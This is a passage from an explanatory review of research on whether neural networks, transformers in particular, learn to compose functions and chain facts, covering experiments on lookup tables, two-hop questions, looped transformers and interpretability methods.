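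*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that a network whose internal features barely change from their random starting state needs a fixed share of the whole addition table, however large the table is. A network that learns new features needs fewer examples.

### Does learning within coverage count as composition?

There is good evidence that the network used an intermediate value in the original two-step task. Pairs with the same f₁(x₁, x₂) had similar internal states, and these states were more alike when the data contained more shared contexts. Chang and colleagues also replaced the internal state for one pair with the state for a pair that had a different intermediate value. At certain layers, this shifted the network's prediction towards the answer for the second pair. The network therefore computed a representation of f₁(x₁, x₂) and used it to produce the answer, which is a compositional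 solution.

But the network can't learn exactly what f₁ outputs, because the training examples don't include the intermediate values. If we renamed all 50 of them and relabelled the entries of f₂ to match, every training example would stay the same. The network can learn which pairs share an intermediate value, just as someone studying the courier's prices can group the routes without knowing what the courier calls each zone. So we can't expect it to report the output of f₁ correctly or pass it to a different function.

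The path-ambiguous task is a less clear case. The network reached 96% accuracy without forming one shared representation of the intermediate value, so it had not learned f₁ as a separate step that works the same way for every x₂. High accuracy within coverage therefore does not show that a network has learned the composition.

Pruthi and colleagues use a stricter test than Chang and colleagues, whose two functions never change and who test only on new data. Each input in the stricter test names a sequence of functions that did not occur in training. Pruthi and colleagues argue that a sequence is truly new only if its overall effect differs from that of every trained sequence. When the functions were random one-to-one tables, networks trained only on final answers scored at least 90% on new data for the trained sequences, but 0% on new sequences.

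## Tests on new combinations of functions the network already knows

Two shifts that wrap at the same number are equivalent to a single shift for every input, so a range hold-out can't detect whether a network has learned only the single shift. A combination hold-out can, because it uses many functions instead of two. For example, a network might train on ten different shifts, each with its own symbol and several partners, but never on the shift by 3 followed by the shift by 4. A network that has stored one total for each training pair has no total for this one, while a network that applies the shifts one at a time needs nothing new. The numbers and shifts are all familiar, so an unfamiliar input can't explain a failure.

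The test must also make it hard for the network to copy the held-out answer from the same two functions in the opposite order, so it helps to leave both orders out of training, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2025.

### A search through 50,000 networks

Random lookup tables rule out arithmetic shortcuts. In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) used tables that map each of the eight three-digit binary strings to another, so that 000 might become 010. A network can only memorise such a table, but the tables can be applied in sequence because the output of any table is a valid input for any other.

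The researchers drew eight tables, which form 64 ordered pairs, including those in which a table follows itself. They trained 50,000 small recurrent networks, which read one character at a time and carry a memory forward. Each network was trained on single tables for a million examples, then on a mix of single tables and pairs for another million. For pairs, it had to output the intermediate string before the final one, although the results were similar without this requirement.

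For every pair of tables, Liška and colleagues held back two of the eight inputs. The networks saw all 64 pairs in training, so this did not yet test new combinations, but a network that had learned both tables and how to chain them could work out the missing answers. On average, the networks got 19.6% of them right. About 2% of the networks, or roughly 1,000, scored above 80%, and 0.75%, or about 375, scored above 90%. Elimination can't explain these high scores, because the tables are one-to-one, so six known answers leave two candidates for the other two inputs, and guessing between them would be right half the time at best.

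To find out why some networks succeeded, the researchers trained 1,000 more networks from the starting weights of one of the best and another 1,000 from those of one of the worst. The two groups scored similarly, so the researchers concluded that the random order of examples and weight updates made the difference. This doesn't contradict the results of Zhang and colleagues, who varied the size of the starting weights, because the starting weights of all 50,000 networks here came from the same range.

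Even the networks that scored well were probably memorising what each pair's label meant, instead of reading it as an instruction to apply one table and then another. When Liška and colleagues gave each pair an arbitrary label that didn't name its two tables, the spread of scores hardly changed. Practice with the single tables didn't help. Among 7,000 networks trained only on pairs, 5.55% scored above 90%, about seven times the share in the main experiment, where training included the single tables.

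A high score therefore suggests that a network has broken the trained pairs into steps, but not that it can chain two tables in a new pair. Liška and colleagues also tested new pairs and reported poor results, without giving figures. The network's design was not the obstacle, because when they trained its memory to follow a hand-designed method and then taught it only the single tables, it was right 96% of the time across the tables and all 64 pairs.

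### How much two groups of functions must overlap

*CTL++* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022) adapted the lookup-table task to test networks on combinations of functions kept out of training. It used 32 random one-to-one functions on eight symbols, split into two groups and applied in chains of up to six. In one version, the training chains alternated between the groups and the test chains stayed within one group, while the other version reversed this. In both versions, the networks also trained on each function alone, with every symbol as input.

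The table shows average accuracy on the new kind of chain. Guessing would score 12.5%. All the networks were essentially perfect on new chains of the trained kind.

| Network | Trained on alternating chains, tested within groups | Trained within groups, tested on alternating chains |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that reads in both directions | 95% | 100% |
| Transformer | 21% | 75% |
| Neural Data Router, a modified transformer | 34% | 75% |

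Individual runs varied widely around the 75% averages. Only 20% of the transformer runs and 32% of the Neural Data Router runs scored above 95%, and none did in the harder version.

Csordás and colleagues then compared the network's internal representations of each symbol when different functions produced it. In a failed run of the easier version, the symbol 6 had one representation when a function in the first group produced it and another when a function in the second group did. Functions in the first group had never received the second representation during training, so they couldn't use it. In successful runs, each symbol had a single representation whichever function produced it.

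A wrong answer on a new combination doesn't prove that the network learned a direct solution. The failed network may well have computed intermediate values and passed them from step to step within each group. It failed on combinations that mixed groups because it encoded those values differently in each group.

A third version measured how much overlap a network needs to develop a single code. The networks were never trained on a function alone. Each chain consisted of two-step units that followed path A or path B, with separate functions for the first and second steps. The two paths shared some second-step functions. The test combined a first step from one path with a second step from the other.

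If the two paths share no functions, the training data don't determine the answers to new combinations, because each path could use its own code without causing an error. In principle, one shared function would be enough if both paths applied it to all eight symbols. The functions are one-to-one, so the two paths would have to use the same code to get its outputs right. In practice, the networks reached perfect accuracy only when about 16 of the 32 functions were shared and each of these received at least six of the eight symbols from both paths. Csordás and colleagues consider this an unrealistic amount of data for richer domains such as language.

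### When a new combination is an old function

Different chains of ordinary functions often have the same overall effect, which almost never happens with chains of random tables. Pruthi and colleagues used six operations on short strings, including sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels and returning the most common letter. If the most common letter is a vowel, several orders of these operations give the same answer. A network can then answer correctly for a new order by treating it as one it already knows.

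To remove this shortcut, Pruthi and colleagues compared the outputs of every pair of sequences on 1,000 random strings. They grouped sequences whose outputs matched on at least 1% of the strings, then put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Networks trained only on final answers scored close to zero on the test sequences. When the two sets shared groups, accuracy rose with the amount of sharing. A high score is therefore weak evidence of composition unless researchers have checked for such overlaps.

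That check can eliminate most of a test set. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) applied it to short programs that transform coloured grids. Training presented every program in rotated, reflected and recoloured forms, so many held-out programs were equivalent to trained ones. Only 6 of the 212 held-out pairs of operations and 100 of the 300 held-out triples were new functions.

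A fair test must also account for where each function appeared in training. Pruthi and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as the test put functions in positions, or next to other functions, where they had appeared less often in training. This happened even in networks trained on intermediate outputs. A network trained on a function only as the first step may fail to use it as the second, even after many training examples of that function.

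### New functions inferred from examples

In the tests so far, a symbol tells the network which function to apply. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, left the network to infer the function from examples in the prompt. Every task had the form

z = ax + by mod 29.

Since a and b can each be any number from 0 to 28, there are 841 tasks. The prompt listed up to 32 examples of x, y and z for one task, without giving a or b, and the network had to predict each z.

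Each task consists of multiplying x by a, multiplying y by b and adding the results. He et al. did not train transformers on these steps separately. They trained them on some of the 841 combinations of a and b and tested them on the rest. They also held out some pairs of x and y, so they could test separately whether a network could handle new numbers in a familiar task and whether it could handle a new task.

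The researchers added training tasks in fours, at the corners of a rectangle on the grid of a and b, such as (2, 3), (2, 7), (5, 3) and (5, 7), rather than at random. Each value of a therefore occurred with at least two values of b. They reasoned that a task is easier to learn if the network has already learned one of its two numbers. They also gave every task equal space in each batch of training examples and used the same x and y for all of them. Without these measures, the training error usually stayed near 3.0, not much better than the 3.4 from guessing among 29 numbers.

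With few training tasks, a six-layer transformer at best learned to handle new numbers in those tasks. It began to solve unseen tasks when training included about 256 tasks, or 30% of the total, but its accuracy on the training tasks fell as it did so. Larger moduli required more training tasks. He et al. suggest that a network with few tasks memorises them all and uses the prompt to recognise which one it has been given, but has to work out the answer from the examples when there are too many tasks to memorise.

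The success could be temporary. With 256 training tasks, the six-layer network's accuracy on unseen tasks rose and then fell as training continued on the same data. With 512 tasks, it did not fall. Some four-layer networks also lost the ability to generalise, but two-layer networks did not. He et al. think that memorising and generalising mechanisms compete inside the network, and that a larger network has enough spare capacity for memorisation to eventually dominate. This decline is the reverse of grokking. Someone who tested only the finished network might conclude that it had never learned to generalise.

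The main accuracy maps in He et al. show the best of three runs, stopped early where that helped. The threshold of 256 therefore reflects what these networks can achieve, and a typical run may do worse.

The networks solved new tasks by two methods. The first uses an example whose x and y are in the same ratio as the question's. If (1, 4) gives 14, then (2, 8) must give 28, because doubling both inputs doubles the answer. The second combines several examples. If (1, 4) gives 14 and (3, 1) gives 9, then their sum, (4, 5), must give 23. Two-layer networks relied on the first method. Four-layer networks used it when the prompt contained few examples and switched to the second when there were more, which made them almost perfect on unseen tasks.

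Neither method needs to find a or b. In the example, where a is 2 and b is 3, the network can answer without computing 2x or 3y. Success on unseen tasks shows that the network has learned a procedure for any function of this form, which is far more than memorising the training tasks. The procedure has its own steps, scaling earlier answers and then adding them. But success isn't evidence that the network computes the parts named in the formula and combines them.

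### The cost of learning a composite from known parts

A network that fails on an unseen composite might still need only a few examples to learn it. Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues measured how many it needs in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024). They trained a language model with 150 million weights from scratch on a composite task and its parts together, labelling each example with its task.

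One of the four tasks gives the model a list of short words. Starting from one word, the model finds that word's left neighbour, looks for the word that begins with the neighbour's last two letters, and outputs the word to the right of that match. It then repeats these steps from the word it has just output. The model could practise every operation outside the composed task, because the simpler tasks included copying a list, copying it in reverse and following the matches.

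The table compares models trained on both the parts and the composite with models trained on the composite alone. The second task also involves following matches, but the model must output them in reverse order with some counts. In the third, the model must find the highest sum of numbers from a list without using two neighbouring numbers.

| Task | Examples of all parts | Examples of the composite | Accuracy with parts | Accuracy without parts |
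|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with neighbours | 200,000 | 500,000 | 93% | 74% |
| Matching with neighbours | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 97% | 98% |
| Reversed matching with counts | 230,000 | 1,000,000 | 74% | 68% |
| Reversed matching with counts | 230,000 | 2,000,000 | 91% | 98% |
| Highest sum | 25,000 | 25,000 | 68% | 67% |
| Highest sum | 25,000 | 200,000 | 99% | 99% |
| Multiplication | 200,000 | 200,000 | 65% | 56% |
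| Multiplication | 200,000 | 1,600,000 | 77% | 77% |

In every task, the model needed more examples to learn the composite than to learn all its parts combined. With 100,000 examples of the first composite, it got none of the test questions right, although it had learned the parts well. Thomm and colleagues conclude that training on the parts did not help significantly and that the model probably learned each composite from scratch.

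The first conclusion is less certain than the high cost. Each figure comes from one run, and learning the parts does seem to have helped in several rows. The model also learned the parts and the composite together, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if it had mastered the parts first.

A model that learns a composite slowly may still end up with a solution that isn't direct. Thomm and colleagues took a model that had learned only the first composite and trained it on one of the parts, a version of the task that also outputs the matched words. It reached 92% accuracy after 8,000 examples, compared with 91% after 100,000 examples of that part in the main experiment. The model had apparently learned something from the composite that it could reuse for the part. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar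 asymmetry, in which training on composites also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for composites.

Some practice in combining skills may matter more than further practice with the separate skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained language models on pairs of mathematical skills by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Their accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69%, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) first trained a model on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. The model improved a great deal if the worked examples had included chains of two problems, but not at all if they had included only single problems.

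These results don't establish a general rule. *Select and Improve* cites an earlier study in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also found that reinforcement learning helped models solve number puzzles whose solutions had shapes absent from that training. A language model's earlier training may have included similar combinations, so it is hard to know how new these puzzles are to the model.

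### Two rules that a network can apply but not chain

The networks that Willkomm and colleagues tested on invented languages had plenty of practice combining rules. They had trained on 100,000 such languages, and almost a quarter of the questions required more than one rule. For each language, they had to work out the words and rules from 14 examples in the prompt.

Willkomm and colleagues built a test from two rules, f and g, that each join the expressions on either side. Rule f reverses their order, and rule g keeps it. If the words a and b stand for the colours A and B, then "a f b" means B A and "a g b" means A B.

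Longer expressions also require a grouping, which the network had to infer from the examples. In one set of languages, the expression "a f b g c f d" has three steps:

- "b g c" gives B C.
- Applying f to a and that result gives B C A.
- Applying f to that result and d gives D B C A.

The prompt showed each rule alone, f and g together in both orders, and each rule with a longer expression on either side. The researchers also listed every grammar of the trained kind that fitted these examples, and all of them gave the same answers to the test questions. Missing information therefore can't explain this failure, though it can explain some of the failures on restricted ranges.

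They asked about the whole expression and, separately, about its two parts. The inner part was "a f b g c", and the outer part was "b c a f d", which supplies the correct inner result as words. The second row of the table uses g, f and g in languages with a different grouping.

| Rules in the expression | Inner part alone | Outer part alone | Whole expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, g, f | 100% | 98.8% | 0% |
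| g, f, g | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |

These figures are for the transformer, over 5,000 sets of questions in each row. The transformer answered every expression of the same length correctly when all three rules were f, so length doesn't explain the errors. A recurrent network also did badly on the whole expressions, but it usually got the parts wrong too, so its result shows little about chaining.

In about 80% of its answers to the first kind of expression, the transformer reversed all four colours, as if every rule were f. A transformer released by the method's original developers also scored 0%, but with different errors. It grouped the rules as the other set of languages would in 54% of its answers, and in some other way in another 36%. That model may have been chaining the two rules correctly but in the wrong order. The scores alone don't show whether it did this or didn't chain the rules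 at all.

The transformer could recombine familiar pieces in other ways. Willkomm and colleagues tested it on 19 output patterns, each seven items long, paired with a form of rule that had never accompanied them in training. It was 95% accurate, against 96% for combinations it had seen. But when they changed a property that all the training rules shared, such as the position of the rule's symbol, accuracy fell to between 13% and 45%, even though the prompt demonstrated the new rule just as often.

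The same limit appeared with single words. In training, every ordinary word stood for one colour. When the examples implied that a word stood for two, the transformer never gave both colours in answer to the word alone. Even in the 328 of 1,000 test languages where it reproduced all 14 examples correctly, including those that used the word in longer expressions, it answered the word alone with one colour.

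## Why a transformer that knows both steps may fail to chain them

A network that fails on a range of inputs missing from training may never have learned the components. Two-hop questions, which require chaining two facts, can rule this out. If a network correctly answers that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, but can't answer when Barack's wife was born, it has learned both components but not how to compose them.

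A transformer's structure helps explain this failure, because information passes through the layers only once, from first to last. Suppose the early layers retrieve the fact that Barack's wife is Michelle, and Michelle's birth year is also stored only in those layers. The later layers then receive "Michelle" but cannot look up the year.

### Facts that a network can recall but not combine

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from random weights on invented facts about 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 of 200 possible relations, and each relation led to another entity chosen at random, making 40,000 single facts. A two-hop question consisted of an entity and two relations, such as Barack, wife and born. Researchers call the intermediate value, here Michelle, the bridge.

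All 40,000 facts appeared on their own in training, but only 95% of them also appeared in two-hop training examples. We can call these the chained facts and the other 5% the isolated facts. The main run had 7.2 two-hop examples for every chained fact, or about 274,000 in total.

The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on new two-hop questions about chained facts never exceeded 9.2%. It then kept rising and was almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps, an example of grokking. On questions that combined two isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps. The training data determined these answers, because they follow from the two facts, but it did not determine the missing entries in Chang and colleagues' random tables.

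Grokking came sooner when training included more two-hop examples per fact. With 18 per fact, accuracy on new questions about chained facts reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data. Adding entities at the same ratio did not speed up grokking, and no ratio helped with isolated facts.

### Two copies of each fact

Wang and colleagues used two methods to find out how the network answered. The logit lens reads the internal state at a given layer as if it were the network's final output. Causal tracing replaces one internal state with the state from a slightly different input and checks whether the answer changes. After grokking, the network answered in two stages:

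- By layer 5, it had looked up the first fact, and the state at the first relation's position represented the bridge.
- The layers above combined the bridge with the second relation and looked up the second fact.

The bridge was readable at layer 5 even before grokking, but changing the layer 5 state had little effect on the answer. The network had probably memorised the training answers and was not yet using the bridge.

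Wang and colleagues explain the later change by how much each solution has to store. Pointwise memorisation needs an entry for each of the 40,000 single facts and each of the 274,000 two-hop examples. The compositional solution needs at most 80,000 entries, one copy of each fact in the lower layers for the first step and another in the upper layers for the second. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, and the network generalised sooner when weight decay was stronger.

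This also explains the failure on isolated facts. The network needs a copy in the upper layers only for facts that serve as the second step of some training example, and isolated facts never do. For questions about isolated facts, the states at layer 5 still represented the right bridge and relation, so the network had completed the first step and failed at the second.

Li's theorem about composition requires every input to each step to have occurred in training. The network learned the isolated facts in its lower layers, so its upper layers never had to combine a fact's bridge entity (the answer to the first step) with its relation. These facts only seem to meet the theorem's condition, because they occurred in training but not as inputs to the upper layers.

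Results on a task that doesn't need a second copy support this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network to compare two entities, for example by age. The network can look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers, then compare them in its upper layers. After long training, it also succeeded on entities whose ages had appeared only as isolated facts.

### Failure follows the second fact

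When a transformer fails a question that combines two isolated facts, we can't tell which fact caused the failure. To find out, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, also tested questions that combine one chained fact with one isolated fact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the test and examined the layers in more detail. (This is not the Zhang group that studied starting weights.) Both studies used an eight-layer transformer and the same kind of invented facts, and found the same pattern. The table gives the results of the 2026 experiment after 3.5 million training steps.

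| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chained | Chained | About 100% |
| Isolated | Chained | Over 80% |
| Chained | Isolated | Near zero |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near zero |

Ye and colleagues confirmed that the second position matters by removing some facts from that position in the training examples. These facts still appeared as the first step of other examples, but the network consistently failed on questions that needed them as the second step. The more training examples used a fact as the second step, the sooner the network learned to use it that way.

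An isolated fact can work as the first step because these transformers process text from left to right. When the network reaches "Barack, wife", its internal state is the same whether the question ends there or continues with "born". Learning the single fact therefore shapes the state that the two-hop question uses.

The state must also have a form that the upper layers can use. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, accuracy rose as the states for isolated facts gradually became similar to those for chained facts with the same bridge. This happened when 80% of the facts were chained, but not when 50% or 30% were. They call the resulting success "illusory" because it is a side effect of the overlap between the two kinds of question. But the network computes the bridge and then applies a second step to it, so its solution for those questions is compositional by the definitions used here.

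The second fact has no such overlap. When the network learns "Michelle, born" as a single fact, the lower layers can get the name Michelle directly from the input. In the two-hop question, that name never appears, and the network doesn't finish forming a representation of it until the middle layers.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by blocking attention in three layers at a time. Blocking it in layers 6 to 8 hardly affected accuracy on single facts, because the lower layers had already retrieved the answer. On two-hop questions, accuracy fell almost to zero when the block kept information about the bridge from reaching the second relation in those layers. The same block in the lower layers made almost no difference.

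They also found that a linear formula could predict the final state from the state at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. For a single fact, the upper layers mostly convert an answer that the lower layers have already retrieved into an output, so training on single facts doesn't teach the upper layers to look those facts up.

If this explanation is right, teaching isolated facts directly to the upper layers should help. Zhang and colleagues took the internal states that represented an entity and a relation, fed them into layer 6 and trained the upper layers to give the answer. Accuracy improved substantially on both kinds of question that the model had failed, although no two-hop training example used an isolated fact.

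A simpler version fed the ordinary input representations of entities and relations into the upper half of the network. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when only the second fact was isolated, but fell from over 80% to about 6% when only the first was isolated, and was about 4% when both were. The upper layers had learned the facts, but the extra training seems to have interfered with the match between the states for isolated and chained facts.

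### The same failure in written English

Tasks with invented symbols could exaggerate the problem, so *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) used short biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each biography included six details, such as a birthday and an employer, and the names of a friend and an enemy. A two-hop question might be about the birthday of someone's friend.

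The researchers divided the people into two groups, with no friendships or enmities between them. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions. When training included no two-hop text or questions, the model correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about the second group, but only 1% of two-hop questions.

Karmim and colleagues then tried nine ways of adding to the biographies, eight of which included two-hop statements about the first group. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose to as much as 76% for people in that group who had not appeared in fine-tuning, but never exceeded 2% for the second group.

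Some of the additions also made the model worse at recalling single facts about the second group, so poor recall contributed to some of the failures. In the run that reached 76%, however, the model still answered 82% of single-fact questions about the second group correctly. If it had recalled each fact at that rate and chained the two, it would have answered about two-thirds of the two-hop questions correctly, but it answered only 1%.

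Adding only statements that named the intermediate person left accuracy at 2%, while adding statements that omitted the person, as the questions did, raised it to between 54% and 71%. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the model learned associations for particular people, not a general way of chaining facts.

### Running the same layers twice

If chaining fails because the upper layers lack a copy of the second fact, one solution is to use the same layers for both steps. A looped transformer does this by passing information through a set of layers twice, so any fact stored in those layers is available on both passes.

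Wang and colleagues found that the network could combine isolated facts when its last four layers shared weights with its first four, though this took much longer than combining chained facts. Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea with two transformer designs, on invented symbols and on sentences based on Wikidata, an online database of facts. The table shows accuracy on each kind of two-hop question.

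| Looped network and data | Both facts chained | Only the first isolated | Only the second isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama design, symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2 design, sentences | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama design, sentences | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The paper's appendix gives lower figures for a looped network on symbols, about 80% with only the first fact isolated and 60% with both. Deeper looped networks did better, so the number of layers may explain the difference.

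For the second pass to work, the internal state that represents Michelle must resemble the state that the name Michelle produces in the first layer. Zhang and colleagues measured this resemblance with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.81 in the looped network and almost exactly 0 in the ordinary one.

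In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) found that looped transformers could follow longer chains than any in their training if they ran more loops when answering. But too many loops made the answers worse, which limited how long the chains could be.

### What the long training adds

Looped networks can take a long time to learn to answer questions about isolated facts. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the networks learn a new method of answering during that time. Their looped network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct bridge began to appear consistently in the middle layers for questions about isolated facts. Accuracy on these questions levelled off only after a million steps.

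On chained facts, however, the network followed the same path before and after grokking: the bridge appeared in the middle layers and the answer in later ones. He and colleagues conclude that long training gradually brings isolated facts into a path that already exists. When they added two-hop examples that used each isolated fact in both positions, the network reached the same kind of solution within 300,000 steps.

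The two papers use "grokking" for different events, which explains the apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that the network mostly memorised its answers before grokking. In the 2024 experiments, grokking was the late success on new questions about chained facts, while in the 2026 experiments it was the later success on isolated facts, which the ordinary transformer never achieved.

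The evidence for an identical path is also limited. He and colleagues identified the path by whether the logit lens could read the bridge, but a readable bridge doesn't prove that the network uses it. Ye and colleagues could read the bridge for 92.1% of chained facts while their network was still memorising, before it could answer new questions.

Getting answers right late in training doesn't guarantee that a model has learned to compose the two steps. In one run, He and colleagues added examples that used the isolated facts only as second steps. Accuracy on questions that combine two isolated facts still rose late in training, as in grokking, but the correct bridge didn't appear in the middle layers. They call this "fake" grokking.

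They then taught their networks 2,000 new facts. A network that had formed the usual path could use a new fact as the first step almost immediately. When the new fact was the second step, the network found the right bridge but gave the wrong answer unless it was trained for much longer or on many more examples. The network with fake grokking memorised the new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones. Reusing layers therefore makes it possible to chain isolated facts, but a network still cannot use every new fact in either position as soon as it learns it.

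### Teaching the network that an output is also an input

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data instead. They point out that a network may represent Michelle as an answer and Michelle as an input in unrelated ways, because learning single facts never requires the two to match. Their solution, the identity bridge, adds examples in which the network receives a bridge and must return it unchanged.

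The training data contained only single facts and these identity examples, with no two-hop examples. Each two-hop question used one of C possible first relations and always the same second relation. When C was 1, several kinds of transformer answered almost every question correctly, but accuracy fell as C rose to 9.

To see why this works, Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified one-layer network in which each input token gives every possible output a score. The network adds the scores and chooses the output with the highest total. If a is the subject, b the bridge and c the answer, then

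scores(a, r₁, r₂) = W(a) + W(r₁) + W(r₂),

where W(a) is the list of scores from a. The relation r₁ raises the scores of all the bridges, and r₂ raises those of all the answers. Only W(a) can favour one answer over another.

Training on single facts makes W(a) score b highly and W(b) score c highly. The identity examples make W(b) score b highly too. Training also tends to keep the table of scores simple, meaning that the amounts by which it stretches inputs in different directions have a small sum. The simplest table that fits the examples makes W(a) resemble W(b), so W(a) also scores c highly. Lin and colleagues prove that when C is 1, this gives the right answer to every two-hop question if the number of entities is large, and that without the identity examples every answer is wrong.

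The simplified network has therefore linked the subject to the answer without computing the bridge. This is a direct solution, even though it answers two-hop questions that never appeared in training. When C is 1, each subject has only one possible answer, so a direct link is enough. With more first relations, a subject has several possible answers, and the link alone isn't enough to determine the right one. This may explain why accuracy falls.

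GPT-2's accuracy fell similarly, and Lin and colleagues conclude that it also tends to rely on the shortcut. Small starting weights and stronger weight decay made the fall less steep. These changes also made the state after a subject and its first relation more like the state for the bridge, which suggests a more compositional solution.

The researchers also looked for direct links in published language models. After fine-tuning the models on single facts, they removed the first relation from some questions, leaving phrases such as "the novel was born in the city of". The probability of the right city still rose, especially for questions the models had learned to answer correctly.

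*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that identity examples are necessary for two-hop reasoning in a simplified transformer. This requirement can't hold for all networks, because the looped networks learned to combine isolated facts without identity examples.

### Putting single facts in the second position

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the two-hop examples and added another copy of each single-hop fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, as in "placeholder, Michelle, born". In a two-hop question such as "Barack, wife, born", the bridge, Michelle, forms at the second token, and the second relation, "born", is the third. The placeholder puts Michelle and "born" in the same positions in the single-hop fact.

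On a small dataset of 200 entities and 20 relations, an ordinary eight-layer transformer then learned to answer all the questions that combined two isolated facts, whereas its accuracy stayed near zero with the original data. The researchers had not changed the network or added any two-hop examples with isolated facts, so a transformer without loops can overcome the failure, at least on this dataset.

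Three further experiments tested which parts of the training data mattered. When only the isolated facts appeared in the new format, the network still couldn't combine them. When the new format included all the chained facts but only some of the isolated ones, the network succeeded on part of the test. Without any two-hop examples, it failed even on chained facts.

These results suggest that position alone isn't enough. A network could look up "placeholder, Michelle, born" in its lower layers, just as it does without the placeholder, and never store the fact in its upper layers. Venuto and Venuto propose that the chained facts provide a link, because they occur both in the new format and as second steps in two-hop examples. They did not examine the network's layers, so it isn't clear whether the upper layers stored a second copy of the isolated facts.

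The method was less successful on the full dataset of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. The network began to combine isolated facts much later and had not reached full accuracy when training ended. Presenting only some isolated facts in the new format no longer helped. Each entity in the full dataset had only a tenth of the 200 relations, whereas every entity in the small dataset had all 20. Having fewer of the possible relations per entity may make it harder for a network to treat different facts alike.

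Venuto and Venuto also tried identity examples without any two-hop training, and accuracy on two-hop questions was zero, even for chained facts. Their task had 20 relations that could occur in either position, so a direct link from subject to answer would have been far less useful than in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

The two-stage account predicts that the bridge becomes readable at an earlier layer than the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found many exceptions in published language models. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B on questions that required two to four facts, keeping only those for which the model got the final answer and each individual fact right. To read an internal state, they inserted it into a different prompt and checked which entity the model then wrote about.

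When both the final answer and the first bridge could be read from Llama 3's layers, the answer appeared at an earlier layer than the bridge in 37.2% of two-hop, 46.0% of three-hop and 69.8% of four-hop questions.

The averages are closer to the expected order. For two-hop questions in Llama 3, the bridge first became readable around layer 5 and the answer around layer 10. The answer came before the first bridge on average only with four hops, at layer 4.2 compared with 5.6 for the bridge. Filtering out unreliable readings shrank that gap to less than one layer.

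Liu and colleagues suggest that the wording of a question can trigger a likely answer before the model has worked through the steps. This direct route could operate alongside the compositional one. A language model's training text may also mention the subject and the answer together, which the experiments with invented facts prevent.

An early readable answer might not affect what the model writes, so the researchers also disturbed the internal states. In GPT-J, the weaker model, disturbing the early layers at the end of the question reduced the probability of the right answer more than disturbing them at the subject. In Llama 3, disturbing them at the subject had a much larger effect than disturbing them at the end. The direct route therefore seems to have more influence in the weaker model, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

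These results are compatible with the explanation for the small networks, where Zhang and colleagues could stop the second step by blocking attention in particular layers. But they make it risky to assume that a large language model answers the same way. It may reach some answers through the bridge and others by association, and could use both on the same question.

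## Looking inside a network for the intermediate value

To find out how a network reached an answer, researchers can look for the intermediate value in its internal states, or change those states and see how the output changes. Both methods can give misleading results, but for different reasons.

### What each method can miss

A transformer's final step compares its last internal state with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score. The logit lens applies this step to a state h from an earlier layer:

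scores = W · norm(h),

where W contains the stored vectors and norm rescales the state. Suppose the task is to add 100 and double, and the input is 922. If 1022 scores highly partway through the network, the state at that layer represents something like the intermediate value. But *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out that this doesn't establish that later layers use it. The logit lens can also miss a value that an earlier layer stores in a different form from the one the final step expects.

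A probe is a small model, often a linear one, trained to predict a chosen value from a network's internal states. It can find values that the logit lens can't, but it may do part of the computation itself. If a state represents 922 as a quantity, a linear probe can output 1022 by adding 100, even if the network never computed 1022. If the inputs are separate symbols instead, a probe that can identify each x can learn to label it with f(x). When several inputs share an intermediate value, researchers can rule out this relabelling by training the probe on some of those inputs and testing it on the others.

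Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the network into another, as in causal tracing. If the output changes, later layers must use something in that state, but it may not be the intermediate value. Suppose copying a state from a run on 300 into the run on 922 changes the answer from 2044 to 800. The state could have carried the intermediate value, 400, or only the input, 300, since both lead to 800. A better test is to change the intermediate value while leaving the input alone, or to copy the state from a run that reached 400 by a different calculation.

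### The compositionality gap

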